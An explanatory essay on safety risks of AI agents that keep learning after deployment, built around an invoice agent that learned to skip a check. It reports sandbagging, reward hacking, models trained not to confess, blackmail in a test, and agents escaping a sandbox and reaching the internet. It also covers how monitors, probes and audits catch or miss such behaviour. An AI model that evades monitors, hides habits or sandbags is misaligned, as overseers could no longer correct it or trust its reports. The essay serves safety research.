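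A careful reader would probably have expected the opposite result, because on shared prompts the deletion teacher's filtered plans contained milder actions than the reversible-action teacher's. A student that simply copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the habit. The pattern of missing plans could have contained information, since the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. However, the effect also appeared in larger models whose filtered data was mostly intact. An archive should therefore include the examples that developers rejected as well as the ones they used.

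Some habits may not spread this way. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase was present, and its students didn't inherit the habit. The Supplier K habit is also conditional, so it might not spread either, though the researchers caution that the trigger-phrase teacher may have learned its habit too weakly. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students nearly always obeyed.

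Nief and colleagues found that the original effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Dang and colleagues used adapters throughout, so their results apply more directly to a system like ENGRAM than to Cursor's retraining of all of Composer's weights.

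Still, something similar seems to happen in a version of Google's Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated the model's odd behaviors, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts for which having a different model write the training answers removed these behaviors, while dropping the prompts did not. The chain of records should therefore include which model and checkpoint wrote each example.

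Subliminal learning is a particular concern for agents that learn on the job, because each version trains on the work of the one before. Dang and colleagues note that it appears mainly when the teacher and student share a base model, and here the two are nearly the same model.

### What deletion leaves behind

Once the investigators have found the Supplier K note, the company will want to remove what the agent learned from it. Deleting the note and the March 3 transcript stops anyone from reading them or training on them again. But as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out, summaries and trained weights can still contain traces of a deleted record.

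Those traces can also multiply. Suppose nobody discovers the false bill until May 20. In April, checkpoint 7 handled 120 genuine invoices from Supplier K and skipped the second check on 108 of them. The company trained on those approvals in run 8 on May 2. If it now deletes every record from March and trains again, the agent could relearn to skip the check from April's 108 approvals. A search for links to the note wouldn't find those approvals, because the agent no longer had the note when it made them.

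Restoring checkpoint 6 is the surest way to undo what run 7 did, since checkpoint 6 never trained on run 7's examples. The company would then have to repeat runs 7 and 8 to recover the other lessons. For run 8, it could remove the 108 approvals, but the rest of April's data would still come from an agent with the habit. Engels and Nanda's result suggests it would be better to have checkpoint 6 process April's invoices again, with instructions to run both checks, and train on those records instead. Nobody has tested this on an agent's own work history. Keeping lessons in separate adapters could reduce retraining.

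Unlearning takes less computing than starting again from an old checkpoint. Developers adjust the current weights to suppress a behavior or a piece of knowledge. The company might train checkpoint 8 on several hundred examples of the agent running both checks on Supplier K invoices. Tests could show that the agent now runs both checks on similar invoices, but they couldn't prove that the old habit wouldn't return in some other situation. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, even a successful edit to one fact can also damage a model's unrelated abilities. The paper also notes that few studies deal with rollback or secure deletion, and recommends stress tests to show that a deleted record's side effects are gone.

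Deleting data on request also conflicts with keeping a complete archive. If Supplier K had asked the company in April to erase its data, the investigators in May would have found a changed checkpoint and no transcript to explain it. The company could have kept a record of only the session's number, date and the training runs that used it. The investigators would then have known which checkpoints the session had affected, but not what the agent had learned from it.

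## Which safeguards assume that a deployed model stays the same?

By May, the invoice company is running checkpoint 8. The developer ran its safety tests on the version it first released, before any of the company's training runs. If the weights had stayed fixed, the results would still apply to the model in use. Much of today's safety work relies on weights staying fixed after release.

### Why safety training comes last

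Developers generally train a model to be capable, then train it to refuse harmful requests, test it and freeze the weights. Safety training comes last, so no later training can weaken it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the continual-learning sequence, calls this the last-mover advantage. Safety training loses this advantage when an agent trains on its own work, because each update changes the same weights that contain the safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

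The order of training seems to matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which training on a task harmed a model's safety more when it came after safety training than before. It also cites a possible explanation from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, which later training can easily change.

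Developers can choose training tasks that won't teach bad habits before release, but an agent that keeps learning after release learns to do well at whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behavior. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. An invoice agent that earns good ratings for fast approvals has a similar incentive to skip checks.

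Data filtering is also at risk. Developers leave dangerous material out of the original training data, but an agent that keeps learning could pick up some of it later. Text memory makes this easier to manage, because a filter can check what the agent saved as well as what it saw.

Developers could try to make safety training the final step again by adding a short round of it before each update, and the post suggests doing this daily. Chan (2025) argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that full alignment training is too large and expensive to repeat. A short round would cost less, but experiments so far suggest that it repairs only part of the damage.

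### How far the agent can move, and who moves with it

The risk depends partly on how tightly updates are bounded, because unbounded updates can add up to move the model any distance from the version that was tested. The Oxford analysis proposes "drift bounds", which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger new tests if it went too far.

A drift bound works only if it measures the right distance. Suppose the company limits the average KL divergence from the tested model to 0.1 nats per invoice. Learning to skip the second check, from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, produces a divergence of 1.76 on each invoice it affects. If Supplier K sends 5% of the invoices and the habit applies only to them, the average is

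0.05 × 1.76 ≈ 0.09 nats,

which is within the limit. An agent that skipped the check for every supplier would average 1.76 and trigger new tests at once. So an average is good at catching broad changes but can miss a narrow habit like the one that let the false bill through.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests adding up the divergence within each session and switching to the original model for the rest of the work once the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1 nat, the first skipped check for Supplier K would trigger the switch. But so would a useful lesson that changed the agent's behavior just as sharply, so a low threshold would block much of what the company wanted the agent to learn. The post presents this as a starting point for research that may not be the best approach.

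If each customer's copy of the agent learns in a separate adapter, there are more versions to test, but a bad habit stays with one customer. In a shared model, a bad habit learned from one company's invoices can spread to every other company.

Sharing also lets goals spread between copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an argument by Alex Mallen that a goal of gaining long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an agent with that goal has a reason to pass it on. Text can be worse than weights in one respect, since an agent can copy a file of notes much more easily than a set of weights. Opaque shared memory is still the greater worry in the post. This is still a forecast about more capable agents, and the invoice example does not depend on it.

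### Testing 144 versions a month

At one update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's training cycle, a developer would produce

30 × 24 / 5 = 144 versions in 30 days.

If a thorough safety evaluation took two weeks, the developer would release 67 newer versions before it finished. If 200 customers each trained a separate adapter at that pace, they would produce 28,800 versions a month. Chan asks people to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 21.6 million versions a month.

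Developers don't need to run every test on every version. Cursor runs automated tests before each release, and a developer could add a full evaluation once a month. The results then depend on which earlier version each new one is compared with. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each update makes a model comply with its safety rules 1% less often than before, 0.99ⁿ of its original compliance rate remains after n updates.

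| Updates | Time at five hours each | Compliance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 hours | 94% |
| 50 | About 10 days | 61% |
| 144 | 30 days | 24% |

A test that allows a drop of up to 2% from the previous version would pass all 144 versions, while one that allows a drop of up to 5% from the original release would fail the sixth. The second test needs no more resources to run, so a developer would have little reason to use only the first. These figures are calculated, not measured, and real updates could improve safety as well as reduce it.

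The Oxford analysis describes how a slow decline might happen without an attack. Users sometimes object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many have a legitimate reason. If the assistant trains on user satisfaction, it could learn that objections usually come from honest people and gradually refuse less often.

Chan warns that with more frequent testing, a model might overfit to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its training. The Oxford analysis also describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to recognize the formal style of test questions and answers them more carefully than ordinary users' questions. Developers can reduce this risk by turning learning off during tests and keeping the results out of the training data.

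### Testing paths as well as snapshots

Since nobody can fully test every version, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose studying how an agent changes over time. In their notation, an agent's answer to an input x comes from the distribution

p(· | z, x),

where z is its internal state, including its weights, notes and conversation so far. A frozen system keeps the same z for everyone. In a learning system, z changes with experience, so two customers can ask the same question and get answers from different distributions.

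The state is far too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarize it as a behavioral profile of what the agent can do (its capabilities) and tends to do (its propensities). For the invoice agent, a profile might include its accuracy with currencies and how often it runs the second check. The trajectory is how this profile changes as the agent learns.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, so its examples of things going wrong come from other work. In one, OpenAI rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality and it began to mention goblins more often. In others, training on narrow misbehavior made models misbehave more broadly, and training on one field made them worse in other fields. Most of these cases involved deliberate training by developers, but they show that training a model on one subject can change its behavior well outside that subject.

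The first proposed tool is a sandbox in which an agent works and learns through many simulated sessions. Some inputs would be scripted, some would come from simulated users who react to the agent, and some would depend on what the agent chose to do next. Evaluators would pause the agent's learning at regular intervals to measure its profile. The invoice company could simulate six months of work for 20 businesses and test the agent after each simulated week.

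Evaluators could then use the recorded paths to train a monitor that forecasts an agent's later profile from its current state and upcoming experience. Before run 7, for example, such a monitor might have warned that 500 approvals without a delivery check would make the agent much more likely to skip that check. The monitor should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and raise an alarm when an agent becomes hard to predict.

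Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that this might fail for reasons familiar from the study of dynamical systems, which include the weather. One is chaos, where tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference between two agents starts at size d and grows at rate λ per update, it reaches size D after about

n = ln(D / d) / λ updates.

Suppose two copies of the invoice agent differ by 0.1 percentage points in how often they skip the check, and the gap doubles with each update. The gap would pass 10 points after seven updates. If the evaluators measured the starting difference ten times more precisely, their forecast would stay accurate for only three or four more updates.

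An agent may also have several patterns it can settle into, which the paper calls attractors, and simulated sessions might lead to only some of them. Suppose 1% of real customers would push the agent into a bad pattern. Even if the sandbox copied real customers perfectly, a test with 100 simulated customers would miss that pattern 37% of the time. Evaluators would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the simulated customers were all more careful than real ones, the evaluators might never see it.

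In both cases, one bad path shows that a problem exists, but no number of good paths can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid these problems through design, for instance with update rules that pull nearby states together. They also suggest capping how much an agent learns before its behavior becomes hard to forecast, and adding circuit breakers that pause learning or roll it back. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* supports research on trajectories but takes no position on whether that research can overcome these obstacles.

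*PATH-Bench* (2026) provides some of the groundwork. It puts eight agents through controlled sequences of tasks and measures how their history affects how well they do later tasks, but not whether they do them safely.

### How much have learning agents drifted?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested both kinds of learning. To study learning in weights, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and checked every 10 steps how safely each responded to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. After training, a separate computer-using agent began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

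Text memory also made an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent with fixed weights spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down useful strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, a customer-service agent kept records of 100 rounds with simulated users. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers read its logs and traced the change to one event between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. They tested only 10 requests at each point, so the exact timing of the change is uncertain.

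If these patterns are typical, weight changes might be easier to forecast because they are gradual, while changes in memory are easier to explain. But the experiments used different models, tasks and measures of safety, so they can't show which kind of learning is safer overall.

Shao and colleagues also tried simple fixes:

| What the agent learned through | Fix | Measure | Before the fix | After the fix |
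|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A short round of safety training | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Coding strategies in text | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals of harmful requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Records of past cases in text | The same instruction | Unsafe responses | 71.8% | 51.4% |

None of the fixes fully restored the original level of safety. But when memories are stored as text, the company can also remove them. In the tests behind the last row, every model had an unsafe rate of zero without its memories.

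More recent work confirms that keeping lessons in text doesn't prevent drift. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that saved experience from harmless household tasks. Attacks on the agents soon succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its starting level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept falling. These findings and Liang and colleagues' results on harmless notes make it hard to argue that readable memory is safe by default.

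The closest thing to a direct comparison involves safety filters instead of agents. *Membrane* (2026) presents a filter that learns by saving text and compares it with filters trained on the same kind of interactions, using types of attack that were new to all of them. In one comparison, the text filter had an F1 score of 90.9 and the trained filter 88.9, where a higher score means catching more attacks with fewer false alarms. The text filter wrongly refused 3.6 to 5.4% of harmless requests, compared with 17.5 to 20.4% for the trained one. Another trained filter reached an F1 of 92.0 but refused about three times as many harmless requests as the text filter. This suggests that, at least for filters, a lesson is more likely to be applied too broadly when it is stored in weights. The same test with the invoice agent would be more informative.

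How much a model's behavior changes also depends on the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of a model's behavior before and after training on new tasks. Imitating examples, as an agent does when it trains on action traces, caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused much smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its original behavior, reduced the harm from imitation but didn't remove it.

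*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that mixing safety examples into each round of training didn't reliably solve this. Models learned stock refusals easily but lost them during later, harmless training. Responses that explained why a request was harmful lasted considerably longer. An agent that will keep learning may therefore need different initial safety training from a frozen model.

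### What control protocols take for granted

Control protocols are checks meant to keep an agent's work safe even if the agent is not trustworthy. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers trust reviews the agent's actions. In untrusted monitoring, the reviewer is as capable as the agent, often another copy of the same model, and developers take precautions in case the two cooperate. In resampling, the system discards a suspicious action and asks the agent to try again.

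These protocols work best when the monitor has roughly the same information as the agent. If the agent has months of experience that the monitor lacks, the monitor may not be able to predict what an action will do. Giving both the same opaque memory would close this gap, but they would then share information that people can't inspect.

In the invoice example, the gap helps. A copy of the original model usually runs the second check, so it has a good chance of noticing that the agent skipped it. A copy with the updated weights has the same habit of skipping the check and might see nothing wrong. But an older monitor would also raise false alarms when the agent applied useful lessons that the monitor had never learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of this with monitors in general, because developers set them up using the released model, whose behavior then changes. A company could run an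 old and a new monitor together and have a person look at the cases where they disagree.

Protocols also assume that the agent doesn't learn from the monitor's verdicts. If those verdicts reach its training, the agent can get better at satisfying the monitor without getting safer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends keeping the verdicts out of training and keeping a trusted monitor's weights fixed. It says it is unclear how hard this will be in practice.

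Resampling depends on a rejected action leaving no trace. With a frozen model, deleting the attempt is enough. An agent that updates its weights as it works could already have learned from the attempt by the time the monitor rejects it.

To address this, the post sensibly proposes withholding each update until the monitor has approved the action. The agent would then never train on a rejected action, and developers could also exclude actions that a monitor had edited. According to the post, this should reduce capability only slightly. The approach would suit a system like Cursor's, where training happens in batches and developers can remove examples before a batch begins.

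Approval still has limits as a filter. A monitor that sees only a matching invoice and purchase order would approve the $4,600 payment, and the agent would learn from it. Choosing examples by approval also passes some information about the monitor's judgments into training, which somewhat undermines keeping the monitor and training separate. Waiting for approval also makes the training data older. If a person took two days to review an action, a model updated every five hours would go through nine more updates in the meantime, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data works less well. Withholding updates keeps the agent from learning from rejected actions, but the company still needs a way to find mistakes that it approved.

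### What the law requires

According to the Oxford analysis, current rules such as the EU's AI Act assume a clear line between developing a system and using it. That is only partly true of the AI Act, which has a provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a similar agent that screened job applicants would.

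Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

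Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after release.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

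A provider can plan how an agent will learn, but it can't list every lesson in advance. Suppose a hiring agent's documentation allows it to retrain weekly on recruiters' corrections as long as it still checks every applicant's references. If the agent learns to skip that check for applicants from one recruitment agency, the change falls outside the plan. It could require a new assessment, but someone would first have to notice the missing checks in the log.

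US law takes a similar approach to medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and can then make those changes without a new application. Such plans suit scheduled updates that are each tested before release better than constant, open-ended learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to go further with medical devices that learn, by running standard tests while the devices learn and monitoring them after approval.

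Learning after release also weakens rules based on the computing power used to train a model. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A small model could become more capable in use and stay below the threshold. An opinion piece in Mint gives the example of SEAL, the system that writes its own training data. It took a 1-billion-parameter model from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. The test was narrow, and solving puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous, but training compute would have been a poor predictor of the result.

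It is also unclear who should pay when a learned habit causes harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The developer knows the most about preventing this, but the insurance agent's use caused the change.

The Mint piece proposes making whoever deploys such a model strictly liable, once the developer has built safeguards that can survive further learning. It compares the developer to an electricity company, whose responsibility ends at the meter. Strict liability seems reasonable when a company trains its own adapter on its own invoices, but less so when customers share one model, because a company could have to pay for behavior the model learned from another customer's invoices.

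## Can a learned lesson be read back out of the weights?

The invoice company kept checkpoints 6 and 7, so it needs to understand only what run 7 changed, not the whole model. If it could, the reviewer might recover the Supplier K rule without the note, and the premise that nobody can read a weight change would be wrong.

The raw differences between the two sets of weights are unreadable, so researchers compare how the two models process the same text. They call this model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines it as looking for differences in features or circuits, the parts of a model's internal computation. Other researchers train models to describe their own changes, and some translate activations into English.

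### Comparing two checkpoints

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a simple comparison can reveal. Their method has five steps:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the model from before training and the model from after it.
2. Record both models' activations halfway up the stack of layers, at each of the first five tokens.
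3. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the result over all the samples.
4. Insert this average difference into a short prompt and see which words the model predicts next.
5. Add a magnified copy of the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and read the answers.

One model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning. The comparison produced words like "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the magnified model brought cats into a joke about a barista.

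The researchers gave such results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also put five questions to both versions of each model, and it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the comparison results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

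The method works so well partly because these models had trained on a single subject. If every example is about cake, a model can reduce its training error by favoring cake on every input, even unrelated text. Adding one sample of web text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no trace.

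Run 7 poses a different problem. All 9,000 of its examples are about invoices, and only 300 of them (3.3%) show the agent skipping the check for Supplier K. The comparison would probably show that the model had learned about invoices, which the reviewer already knows.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For each token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

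Δ(v, x) = new score − old score.

One method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after training at each point in a text, then counts how often each token appears in those lists. A model trained on cake baking may raise the score of "cake" even in an article about something else. At every level of dilution tested, up to two parts of unrelated text to one part of training data, this method worked better than comparing activations.

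An extension of the method sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, it produced separate groups for cake and code. It also found a group of words in capitals, which came from headings in the training documents. On models with many hidden biases, the basic method picked up tokens related to more than a third of the biases. So the method can partly separate lessons that training has mixed, although two unrelated subjects are much easier to tell apart than two rules about invoices.

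More detailed comparisons break activations into features, each ideally standing for one concept. A crosscoder learns a single set of features from both models and flags those that are strong in one and weak in the other. If run 7 had created a feature for "supplier that needs no delivery check", a crosscoder might find it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, warns that apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers trained the comparison tool. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder for small, narrow changes. In its tests, unflagged features consistently failed to change behavior, a good sign that the tool had flagged the right ones.

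### Asking the model what it learned

The reviewer could also ask the invoice agent what changed. The agent has no reason to hide its habit, but it may not be able to describe it.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to report what a weight change had taught them. They made 4,760 small weight changes whose content they knew. Each one caused a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with the right three-digit code. They then trained one extra adapter on 4,660 of these changes, so that a model loaded with the adapter and any one of the changes would name the topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

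On the 100 held-out changes, a 4-billion-parameter model with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5, without needing the code. Without the adapter, the model scored 1.21 on the same question. Asking it 20 ordinary questions and guessing from the answers raised the score only to 1.38.

The adapter could name the topic but not the code that triggered it. Adapters trained to report the code instead got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that this may be like a password check, where a program can recognize the right password but there is no easy way to work backward to it. The adapters also didn't transfer to other tasks. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when used to summarize what a model had learned from news stories.

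For the invoice agent, the hidden behavior is skipping the second check, and the trigger is the supplier's name together with the amount. With a similar adapter, the agent might write "I approve invoices without opening the delivery record" but leave out Supplier K and the $5,000 limit, both of which the reviewer would need to find the payments at risk. The supplier's name could be easier to recover than a random code, though, because it appears throughout the agent's work.

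In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a model with 70 billion parameters. They built nearly 700 practice models in eight categories and added a second round of training that favors accurate reports over invented ones. They tried one adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The answers never included the underlying goal of getting high scores.

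False reports are a serious weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from those models, but also in 15.8% of responses from models that had other problems. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent is sandbagging, and one response contains such a claim. The chance rises only to

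(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 10%.

A claim like this justifies running a test, but not undoing a month of training. Building the practice models is also expensive, although one adapter can then check many later versions of the same model.

### Translating activations into English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text without practice models or labeled examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn those paragraphs back into the activation. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original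 activation.

They measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in this score requires the text to make sense to people. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

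The explanations have helped researchers trace at least one trained-in habit to its cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

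Another case is closer to a skipped check. The researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 called the tool, then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. The reviewer of the false bill could read explanations from the moment the agent approved payment. If they described the supplier as trusted or the delivery record as unnecessary, she would have some evidence that the agent had learned to skip the check rather than overlooked it.

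But the explanations might not mention the missing step. The agent may have learned only that approval follows a matching purchase order, in which case its activations may not represent the missing step at all. Explanations can also include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than names or quotations, and trusted a claim more when it recurred at several neighboring tokens. A theme such as "routine approval" would therefore be fairly believable, but an autoencoder often gets details like "Supplier K" and "$5,000" wrong.

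The computation required limits how widely a company could use the verbalizer. It generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so translating a 2,000-token invoice session would take about a million tokens. Translating only the ten tokens around the approval would take about 5,000, but someone would first have to know which approval looks suspicious.

### Probes and live monitoring

Activation probes are much cheaper. A probe is a simple classifier that gives an activation h the score

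w · h + b,

where w is a list of numbers with one entry for each entry in h, and b is a constant. Developers collect activations from labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and choose w and b to separate the two groups. From then on, they can check every token as the model works and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Despite their doubts about white-box methods in general, Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products.

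A probe detects only what its developers train it to detect. The invoice company could train one on examples from checkpoint 6, some where the agent skips the check because of the Supplier K note and some where it runs both checks. It could then test whether the probe also reacts when checkpoint 7 skips the check without a note. The probe could miss the habit even if checkpoint 7 has it, because context distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, not its activations.

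OpenAI now uses probes as part of a larger system. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused limited internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It restored access after building new tests and starting to monitor the model's whole course of action.

In October, OpenAI described an expanded system with several layers, as Business Today reports:

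1. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations.
2. Reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use.
3. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in.
4. Human responders investigate the alerts.

The system covers all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, along with evaluations and internal use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI tested it on recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A live case is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran this test. In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert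 three minutes later.

In both incidents, agents did something they clearly weren't allowed to do. The $4,800 false bill would probably pass every layer unless a reviewer model spotted the missing check in the log, because the agent used its normal tools to do its normal job. OpenAI's system is good evidence that probes are practical as a first filter, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recover a lesson.

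### What have blind audits found?

A fairer test of all these methods is to hide a behavior in a model and ask investigators to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B and trained them not to confess. Each model had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

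Every investigator could chat with the model. Most also had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Best tool for examining internals | 44% |
| Many varied openings of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues reported the figures for the introspection adapter and the best internal tool. They used the same benchmark and reported 53% for the next-best method, so the adapter's lead is between one and six points. Clever prompting did about as well without access to the model's internals.

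Some tools made investigators worse at finding a model's faults. One pushed the model's activations toward honesty, which led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigators wasted time on them. In another case, a model cheated on coding tests, and an internal tool correctly pointed to the format of programming contests. The investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A person would need to make the same leap from a topic to a behavior to get from "delivery record" to "skips the delivery record for one supplier".

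The kind of training also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents describing their behavior and had the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The invoice agent learned from demonstrations, which may make its habit harder to find than if the company had trained it on text that stated the rule, but nobody trained it against confessing.

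Anthropic tested its autoencoders in a similar game, using a model that exploits biases in its scoring system. To win, an AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool won 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Even with the new tool, at least 85% of audits did not find the motive.

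Human investigators have had mixed results. In a 2025 contest that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a similar hidden motive. In another that Kocher and colleagues cite, a team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging and on which tests. It classified only one model correctly.

The invoice company's task would be easier in one respect, because it can run the same invoice through checkpoints 6 and 7, while the tools in AuditBench examined only the trained model.

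### From planted habits to ordinary lessons

Nearly all these tests used models in which researchers had planted a behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. An agent that consolidates a month of work into its weights learns thousands of small things at once, most of them useful, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check an audit against.

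In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to ordinary learning so far. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had trained for their own purposes and measured whether each one had made the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests, in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. Each method had to judge whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

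They also designed a new introspection adapter that receives the original model's activations and the effect of the fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can use the comparison directly. This requires the learning to be in a separate adapter, as in ENGRAM, so the method wouldn't work as designed on a system like Cursor's, which changes all the weights.

These are the results for models that the methods hadn't seen before, in categories that they had:

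| Method | Correct, Qwen3-14B | Correct, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| New introspection adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

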